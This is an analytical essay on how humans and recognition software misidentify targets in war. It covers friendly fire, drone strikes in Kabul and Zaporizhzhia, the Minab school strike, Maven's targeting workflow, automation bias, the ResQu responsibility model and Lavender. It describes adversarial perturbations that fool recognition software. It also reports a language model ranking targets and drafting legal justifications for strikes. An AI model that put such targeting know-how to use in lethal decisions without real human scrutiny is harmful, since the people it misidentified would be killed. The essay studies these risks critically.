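One reason for human error is that the picture contains too little detail. In 1958 John Johnson, an engineer working for the US Army, measured how much detail people need to make out an object through a night sight. His observers viewed scale models of vehicles and of a soldier. He expressed this detail as the number of pairs of dark and light lines that would fit across the object's smaller dimension. To succeed half the time, observers needed about one pair to notice an object, four to recognise its class, such as tank or truck, and a little over six to name the model. Engineers still call these numbers the Johnson criteria.

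A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of lines. The cheap drone camera from the earlier example has 640 pixels across a field of view of 100 degrees. With it, a pilot could notice a vehicle 2.3 metres high at about 310 metres, but would have to come within about 77 metres to recognise its class and 48 metres to name the model. With the better camera, the last two distances grow to about 590 and 370 metres. At each of these distances, an average observer is still wrong or unsure half the time, and the criteria do not cover working out which side the vehicle belongs to.

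Soldiers sometimes mistake their own side for the enemy. In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths, or 24 per cent. That percentage depends as much on how many Americans the Iraqi army killed as on how many died from friendly fire, so it is not an error rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. If the Iraqis had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 per cent of the total. Calculating an error rate would require the number of correct identifications, which is missing here, as it is for Afghanistan. Armies have little reason to record it.

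Some of these mistakes involve both machines and people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system had identified the jet as an incoming missile, and the Americans fired on its recommendation. A British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the jet's failure to broadcast its identity. Counting the deaths only as a human error or only as a machine error would be arbitrary.

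More time and better pictures don't always help operators identify a target correctly. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. They mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed to the mistake. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

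The crew in Kabul identified the car, the man and the containers well enough, but misinterpreted what they saw. Eight hours of watching gave them more chances to fit each new observation into the story they already believed.

Something similar may have happened to the platoon Ramos led in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They wounded two fellow Rangers, one by gunshot and one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

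Three agreeing sources sound almost conclusive. If a friend and an enemy are equally likely beforehand, and each source is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right when they agree is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98\%$$

But this holds only if the sources are independent. If the intercepts led the snipers to expect an enemy, and the snipers' report led the machine-gunners to expect one, the second and third sources added much less than they seemed to. If each source only repeats the one before, the figure is still 80 per cent. Several cameras running the same recognition software have the same weakness, because they may all misread the same shadow.

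Ramos thinks software might have prevented his mistake by flagging contradictions between the sensor feeds, and he opposes letting it make the decision. His position is reasonable, but his case supports using software as a check better than it supports leaving the decision to a human. His men shot the wrong people even though he had experience, good equipment and the human judgment he wants to keep.

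### New terrain, camouflage and decoys

Recognition software tends to fail when the battlefield differs from its training images. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that the system's success rate drops elsewhere. Liezenga and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by giving their detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. This improved the detectors' performance on aerial views of military sites but made them worse at recognising people and vehicles from the ground. More training data helps if it resembles the images the weapon will encounter, but otherwise it can make recognition worse.

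Laboratory tests often hide this problem because their training and test images are almost the same. MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of mostly Soviet-designed vehicles, is the standard test in its field, and classifiers commonly score above 99 per cent on it. But the vehicle list in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) shows that the training and test images are of the same individual vehicles, with the radar looking down at 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for the test. A classifier that did well might have learnt to recognise one particular T-72, serial number A64, including its dents, and could still fail on a T-72 with a different fuel drum.

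Many developers train classifiers on artificial images because armies can't easily photograph enemy equipment in every condition. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on simulated radar images identified real ones correctly 81 per cent of the time with one simulator and 86 per cent with another. Training on images from both raised accuracy 1.6 percentage points above the better score. About a fifth of the T-72 images were misclassified as T-62s, an older tank of similar size and shape. When the researchers counted both as "main battle tank", accuracy rose to 92 per cent.

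Whether that confusion matters depends on the war. An officer who wants to destroy tanks may not care which model they are, but Pierson points out that the difference between a T-72 and the newer T-90 can have operational, legal and political consequences. The problem is worse in Ukraine, where both armies use the T-72. Even a perfect classifier of tank models couldn't determine which side a T-72 belonged to. It would also need markings, location, movements or a radio signal, and the enemy can imitate some of these.

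Camouflage can also defeat automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles have to move in the open. CSIS is more favourable, saying that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Both could be right if they are describing different sensors. A wooden tank may look convincing in daylight, but software that combines a normal camera with a thermal one could notice that it lacks the heat of a running engine. Still, Matviyuk's statement deserves some weight because he sells such drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. CSIS also says that the software needs constant new data as the enemy adapts.

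The usual false positive rate does not show how often software mistakes decoys for tanks, because developers measure it on ordinary objects such as cars and tractors, which nobody designed to look like tanks. Suppose the enemy puts 80 good decoys beside 20 real tanks, and the software marks 90 per cent of each as targets. It marks 18 tanks and 72 decoys, so its positive predictive value is 20 per cent, even if it has never mistaken a tractor for a tank. Decoys can also cost much less than the drones that attack them.

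Human observers fall for decoys too, and most decoys were designed for them. Software adds a new vulnerability, because an enemy who obtains a copy can test thousands of patterns against it until one lowers the score it gives a target. A person looking at the same pattern might see only an oddly painted truck. Zhou and colleagues say that radar recognition software must withstand such *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an image that cause a large error. Drones carry their software into enemy territory and sometimes fail to explode, so armies can't assume that the enemy has no copy. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images could quickly become obsolete as opponents modify equipment and practise deception.

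### Civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender

A tank is a military object wherever it is, but many other potential targets are lawful or unlawful depending on how they are used and what people are doing, which may not be visible in a picture. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Ramos describes a child crouching beside a road who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In each case, the software could correctly identify a child without determining what the child is doing.

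He concludes that AI "structurally cannot replace" human judgment in close combat, and that more data or computing power wouldn't change this. Training is difficult because it requires labels, and nobody can reliably label thousands of pictures with what the people in them intended. But that doesn't make the task impossible for software. People infer intentions from posture, movement and context, all of which a camera can record over time, and they are often wrong, as they were in Kabul. A fair comparison would measure how often people and software err in the same situations, but there seem to be no public results for either.

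A building's status can change while it looks the same. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that an American inquiry traced the strike to outdated targeting data that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound. According to Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website. Checking the wall, the playground or the website might have saved the children, but a closer look at the roof would have helped very little. The United States used Maven in the campaign, but officials blamed the old data, so the case counts as human error unless further evidence emerges.

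Surrender changes a person's status within seconds. A soldier who drops his weapon and raises his hands still wears the same uniform, and a classifier trained only to identify soldiers would still label him as one. To recognise surrender, software would have to detect the gesture, distinguish it from throwing a grenade or climbing out of a trench, and cancel an attack that may already have started. A drone diving at 20 metres per second from 100 metres away has five seconds to do all of this.

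In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered. This is no evidence that software can recognise a surrender. The Decoder stresses that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", and that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in 2024. If they also did so in 2026, the Russians surrendered to people who were watching through cameras.

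Wounded soldiers present a similar problem. International law protects those who can no longer fight, but a man lying still in a ditch may be unconscious, or he may be taking cover with a loaded rifle. Thermal cameras can show that he is warm and whether he moves, but not whether he is able to fire. A human pilot who saw the explosion that injured him has better evidence than a drone that arrives a minute later, unless the drone receives that information too.

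These cases also call for a different threshold. Marking too few tanks is the cautious error, but missing a sign of surrender can kill a protected person, so a cautious designer would want the drone to break off even when the software gives surrender a low score. Fake surrenders would then be an effective defence, and an army whose drones kept turning away would be tempted to raise the threshold.

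### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, one of a group of about six, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. It struck a nearby apartment building and exploded close to people who were taking shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* recounts a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, in which Ukrainian officers and specialists concluded that software had chosen the drone's final target. They believed the software had probably chosen the station's propane tanks.

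Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the experts' evidence from this and other drones of the same type: cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, no radio signals during the flight, and a small Nvidia computer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted and held terrain images for navigation. The experts said that its code showed which objects the software had learnt to recognise and attack.

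The code is the most important part of this evidence because a drone without antennas could simply be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, and many drones use small computers for navigation. But the experts who read the code were on the Ukrainian side. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own, which supports the account of the equipment but not of what the software did.

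Even if the experts are right, it is debatable how much the drone decided. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators had directed it to a specific petrol station and that it selected its target during the final stretch of its flight. The American definition lets an operator select a whole group of tanks as the target, so someone could argue by analogy that the Russians had selected the station and the drone was semi-autonomous. Hindustan Times, however, says the operators sent it to an area without designating a target. The stronger reason to call the drone autonomous is that, before the software chose a propane tank, nobody had confirmed that one was there or looked at what was around it.

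The three people died because the drone, according to The Insider, failed to get around a building on its way to the tanks, not because the software mistook them for a target. In the engagement sequence, identification may have worked but steering failed. If the steering had worked, the drone would have hit a tank of flammable gas at a petrol station, with people sheltering nearby. More accurate recognition would not have made the attack safer for them, because the people who trained the software had chosen propane tanks as a target.

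Several accounts describe the attack as a first, but they mean different things. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians, and in Rzeczpospolita's version she added the condition that the findings are confirmed. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians anywhere. That claim requires a narrow definition, since the broadest one includes landmines, which have killed civilians for generations. It also covers only reported cases. Ukrainian officials say that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. If every drone in an attack exploded as intended, there would be much less evidence of how the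 drones selected their targets.

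## What human review of machine targeting adds and costs

Armies usually have a person approve or reject the possible targets that recognition software marks, so the error rate that matters is that of the person and the software together. Some critics go further and think it is a mistake to compare humans with machines at all. A person and software working together can do better than either alone, because each may catch the other's errors, but they can also do worse.

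### From detection to strike order

The best-known pairing of this kind is the Maven Smart System, from the Pentagon's Maven project. As a decision-support system, it proposes or ranks targets and leaves approval to people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps. The system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, first combines data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Recognition software searches the images and puts a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. If a user selects a target to attack, an algorithm ranks nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time needed to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

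*From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, adds that operators approve, reject and rank the targets in a window called the Target Workbench. In the war against Iran, Maven also proposed munitions and directions of attack, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A reviewer can learn from that draft why the strike might be lawful, but it provides no independent evidence that the software identified the target correctly.

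### What the speed figures count

In Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven, an American targeting officer said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the system, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. MeriTalk reports that in the first exercise of the series, in December 2020, the corps took 743 minutes for a digital target. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, presents the exercises as a successful collaboration between soldiers and technology companies.

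A faster process can still leave people as much time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, they could finish the same analysis in about a thirtieth of the time. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That may be true, but none of these figures comes with an error rate. The officer's 45 seconds are also more worrying than Cukor's percentages, because they seem to cover the approval itself, where a person can save time by looking less closely.

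Commanders want targeting to go faster still. According to Breaking Defense, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise, and that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty officers dividing the work would have 72 seconds.

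In the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Many people worked in parallel, so nobody had to review a target in 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers sharing the work equally would have had almost half an hour per target. American planners had also listed at least some of the sites years earlier, and the number of strikes depends on missiles and aircraft as well as software. Maven's contribution is uncertain. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

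The US Air Force has tested software on a later step, matching aircraft and weapons to targets. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), battle managers do this with and without AI tools. After the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force announced that the software had made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, with a similar error rate. It later reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were workable, compared with 97 per cent for the best software. These are the Air Force's own figures, and comparing the best of several programs with people in general favours the software.

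Major General Robert Claude gave a less enthusiastic account of one such trial in September 2025. The software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, so someone has to check them all. If checking each plan takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write their three.

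### Errors at that pace

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign in Iran, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI turned hours or even days of work into seconds. CSET quotes him at the start of a paper that recommends such software for other military tasks too. No one has published an error rate for the first day. An error rate of 1 per cent across 1,000 targets would have meant ten wrong strikes.

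The strike on the school in Minab is the error that became public. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blamed people for supplying the outdated data. Later reports of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, based on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* suggests that the full findings will stay secret for some time.

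According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the order for an overwhelming assault then shortened the time for finalising targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes, and that some of them expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence of an error in its software. So the staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think Maven was meant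 to provide. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

If the officials are right, the software made people check less, and a test of Maven's recognition accuracy would not have revealed this. The New York Times (2026) notes, however, that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war anyway, and The New Indian Express finds no evidence that the software chose to attack a school.

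Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies. Software that reviews human work this way may be more useful than a person who glances at the software's work, because it can check every target on a long list against every database it can access.

### How much a reviewer contributes

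On the road with 1,000 vehicles, the software marked 67, of which 18 were tanks. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false marks and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones. On average, the reviewer spares about 39 civilian vehicles and wrongly rejects about two tanks, leaving 16.2 tanks and 9.8 civilian vehicles marked. The positive predictive value rises from 27 to 62 per cent, but it stays at 27 per cent if the reviewer approves every mark. At 45 seconds per mark, reviewing all 67 takes about 50 minutes.

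A 62 per cent chance that the target is a tank is still well below the 90 per cent needed to justify firing if destroying a bus is nine times as bad as letting a tank pass. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the chance to 88 per cent, but only if the two judgments are independent.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to measure the human contribution and applied it to an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. In the model, the person and the machine each have a *sensitivity* and a *criterion*. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the number of standard deviations separating targets from non-targets on the scale that the person or machine uses to judge them. With a neutral threshold, a $d'$ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers and a $d'$ of 2.3 gives 87 per cent. The criterion is the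 threshold for marking something as a target. A rational reviewer uses two thresholds, requiring less evidence for an object that the machine has marked as a target.

If $Y$ is the machine's classification and $X$ is the person's decision to attack or not, the human share is

$$R = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of the decision, which measures how hard the decision is to predict. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is zero if the person always follows the machine, because no entropy remains, and 100 per cent if the person ignores it.

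In an example where a fifth of the objects are targets, the human share is between 40 and 60 per cent when the person and the machine are equally sensitive and both good, and between 60 and 80 per cent when they are equally poor. It falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and it is close to zero above three times. The share can rise again if the person weighs the errors differently from the machine's designers. With a machine three times as sensitive, it rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the two criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did should therefore overrule even a very good machine fairly often.

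Douer and Meyer leave time out of their model and suggest it for future work. Haste presumably makes a reviewer less able to tell targets from other objects. If a reviewer who was as good as the machine became half as good when rushed, the share would fall to about 20 per cent. Douer and Meyer also assume that the person and the machine judge different, uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar echo. A reviewer who looks at the same picture as the software, with a yellow box already drawn on it, doesn't meet that condition and may add less than the model predicts.

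The measure has a more serious weakness. It reflects how far the decision departs from the machine's output, but not whether the departure is an improvement. The table applies the formula to four reviewers of the 67 marks, none of whom looks at the unmarked vehicles.

| Reviewer | Tanks approved | Other vehicles approved | Positive predictive value | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0% |
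| Tosses a coin for each mark | 9 | 24.5 | 27% | 32% |
| Checks half, approves the rest | 17.1 | 29.4 | 37% | 22% |
| Checks every mark | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 37% |

The reviewer who tosses a coin scores nearly as high as the careful one, but halves the list without improving it. A low share therefore shows that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, but the review isn't necessarily useful when the share is high. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) extended the approach to single past events, where an investigator would want to know both how much the person contributed and whether it helped.

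### Too much trust and too little

People often accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of those events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were correct and the students knew they were reliable.

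Ericka Rovira and colleagues found something similar in 2007 with a task closer to Maven's. Volunteers had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Correct advice from the software made them faster and more accurate. Wrong advice harmed their decisions more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. This difference appeared with the more reliable of two versions, which people had more reason to trust. A system that ranks weapons and proposes strikes is the riskier kind, because it recommends decisions.

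How readily people defer to an algorithm varies with their experience of AI, but not linearly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them revise their answers with advice from a human or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so trained targeting officers might behave differently.

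Distrust can do harm too. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it came from a group of short, intact items or an overlapping group of long, defective ones. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap and the reliability of the light to create four conditions, in which the student and the system were each either weak or strong at the task.

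| Person's $d'$ | System's $d'$ | Best possible $d'$ of the pair | Measured $d'$ of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The pair beat its better member only when the two were equally good. Weak inspectors paired with a strong system should have given their own judgment 12 per cent of the weight in the decision, but they gave it 46 per cent because they overrated themselves. They would have done better by following the light every time. The students had up to 30 seconds per rectangle and nobody's life was at stake, so the numbers don't carry over to a targeting cell. But the experiment does show that adding a person to a good machine can make its decisions worse.

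Following a good machine against one's own judgment can even be rational. Suppose that the software is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right in

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8} \approx 96\%$$

of cases. A reviewer who always insisted on her own view would add far more errors than she removed. She becomes useful when she knows something that the software doesn't, such as that the building has a school's website.

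### A misread screen, a wrong classification and a twenty-second check

The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their computer before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The airliner was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and broadcasting a civilian code, but men in the operations room reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and one had associated it with a military code. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the data. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting gunboats.

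The machine's altitude readings were right, so automation bias can't explain this error. But the display was partly to blame. The large screens didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small one and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An automatic mode would have used the correct altitude, but this might not have saved the airliner, which was flying towards the ship and didn't answer its warnings. The system would have fired or held fire according to rules the crew had entered beforehand.

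The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would have done better to doubt the system's classifications. The British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet found that the system had classified it as a missile that homes on radars, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't easily ask anyone with better information. Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, whose American F/A-18 the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

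A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Even one false alarm per 10,000 sorties would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The crews formally had a decision to make, but without another source of information they could hardly tell a false alarm from a real one. In Douer and Meyer's model, their own sensitivity was close to zero, so a rational crew would also have followed the machine. Better communications would probably have helped them more than a warning against overreliance.

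The most disputed case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly used data on the people of Gaza to estimate who belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their account in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army had approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

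If that account is right, the review could have caught almost none of the errors. Checking that a target is male removes women whom the software has marked by mistake, but it doesn't distinguish a fighter from a policeman, a relative or a man with the same name. If the software marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. That figure is only an illustration, since the sample may not have represented the whole list and the army did not attack everyone on it.

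The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside body has audited the target files, so the dispute remains unresolved. The officers have direct knowledge of how they worked and described their own conduct unflatteringly, which counts in favour of their account, but they can't establish how common the practice was across the army.

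The 20-second review time is weak evidence by itself of how good the review was, although it has attracted most of the attention. Twenty seconds is more than enough to notice that an aircraft is climbing, if the screen shows it. The drone crews in Kabul had eight hours and still misjudged their target.

### In the loop and on the loop

A reviewer who must approve each attack and one who may stop it can reach the same decisions if they have enough time to review every target fully. Douer and Meyer find that the two can also have the same share in determining the outcome, as long as time plays no part. When time is short, the targets that the reviewer doesn't get to are attacked only under the second arrangement.

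Suppose the vehicles on the road will be out of range in 25 minutes. At 45 seconds each, a person can check about half of the 67 marks in that time. The unchecked half escapes if a person must approve each attack (in the loop), but the weapon attacks it if it needs no approval and a person can only intervene to stop it (on the loop).

| Arrangement | Tanks attacked | Other vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
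| In the loop, half checked in time | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| On the loop, half checked in time | 17.1 | 29.4 |
| Either arrangement, all checked | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Full autonomy | 18 | 49 |

Keeping a person in the loop lets nine tanks escape here but spares more than 24 other vehicles. Removing the person would be very hard to justify, because only 27 per cent of the unchecked marks are tanks. The case for human review weakens when nearly every mark is right. If 66 of 67 alarms were real missiles heading for a ship and the other was a friendly aircraft, leaving half the alarms unanswered would let 33 missiles through and spare, on average, half an aircraft. A commander can therefore justify supervision on the loop much more easily for missiles over open water than for vehicles on a road with civilian traffic. The 2003 Patriots were a harder case because they faced missiles in a sky full of friendly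 aircraft.

Human review can become rubber-stamping whether operators must approve each strike (in the loop) or supervise the machine and can intervene (on the loop). ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement, argues that this happens to supervision on the loop when decisions come too fast and operators trust the machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which said of approval in the loop that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgment. The delegation used this to argue against a strict requirement of human control, and added that automation can carry out human judgment. That is true of the limits a crew sets on a ship's gun before an attack, but it is less convincing for software whose designers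 can't predict how it will classify an unfamiliar object.

ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. For the 67 vehicles, that would add less than six minutes even if one person reviewed them one at a time. Five seconds would give an operator a chance to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a marked ambulance. The delay would not have saved the school in Minab unless the screen had shown the note from 2019.

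## Whether machines make fewer errors overall

Even a fair comparison of machines and people at every step from detection to strike would not show whether an army that switched to autonomous weapons would kill fewer people by mistake. That number also depends on whether the errors happen one at a time or all at once, and on how many more attacks the army makes.

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether machines make fewer errors overall, with few numbers on either side. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, pointed out that both camps ask whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but study the weapons and hardly look at the soldiers. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, then supplied much of the missing analysis of soldiers in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He accuses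 critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons well under fire. Because real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, he thinks a machine only has to do better than they do, and he expects this to happen eventually.

### The evidence about soldiers

Some of Heller's evidence comes from tasks close to the real one. In one series of experiments, operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged whether aircraft on their screens were friendly or hostile. A misleading clue distorted their judgement more when it came early, because they gave too little weight to the accurate information that followed. American military cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Students holding a gun were more likely than those holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands.

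People make more errors when they are tired. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another experiment, 49 minutes of a demanding mental task made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot when they shouldn't.

Similar mistakes happen in war. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians, partly because its arches resembled those of a nearby Taliban base. Arches are common in the region, so they didn't help identify the building. Trabucco and Heller describe another case in Afghanistan, in which American soldiers attacked a group of women and girls who were cutting grass, killing one and injuring four. The soldiers mistook their metal sickles for guns and inferred that the group was male because nobody was wearing a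 headscarf. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass in them.

All this shows that soldiers make serious identification errors, some of them systematic, but not how often they make them. A 16 per cent increase could mean a rise from 5 errors in 100 decisions to 5.8, or from 50 to 58. Heller gives no figure for rested Norwegian cadets, so it is unclear how much of the sleep-deprived cadets' obedience was due to lack of sleep. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, but that is a share of deaths, not an error rate.

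His evidence about machines is weaker. He cites a Chinese company's program that sorted pictures of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a security product that recognised certain types of weapon with almost 95 per cent certainty. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of how well the product would work on a battlefield. If a detector found 95 per cent of guns and wrongly reported a gun on 5 per cent of unarmed people, only 16 per cent of its alarms would be right in a market where one person in 100 was armed.

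Heller has a better argument that doesn't depend on these figures. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information where a soldier would fire to save his own life. This would be an advantage for a robot searching a house, but less so for a ship's gun, which has to fire in time to protect the crew, or for a drone that is already diving.

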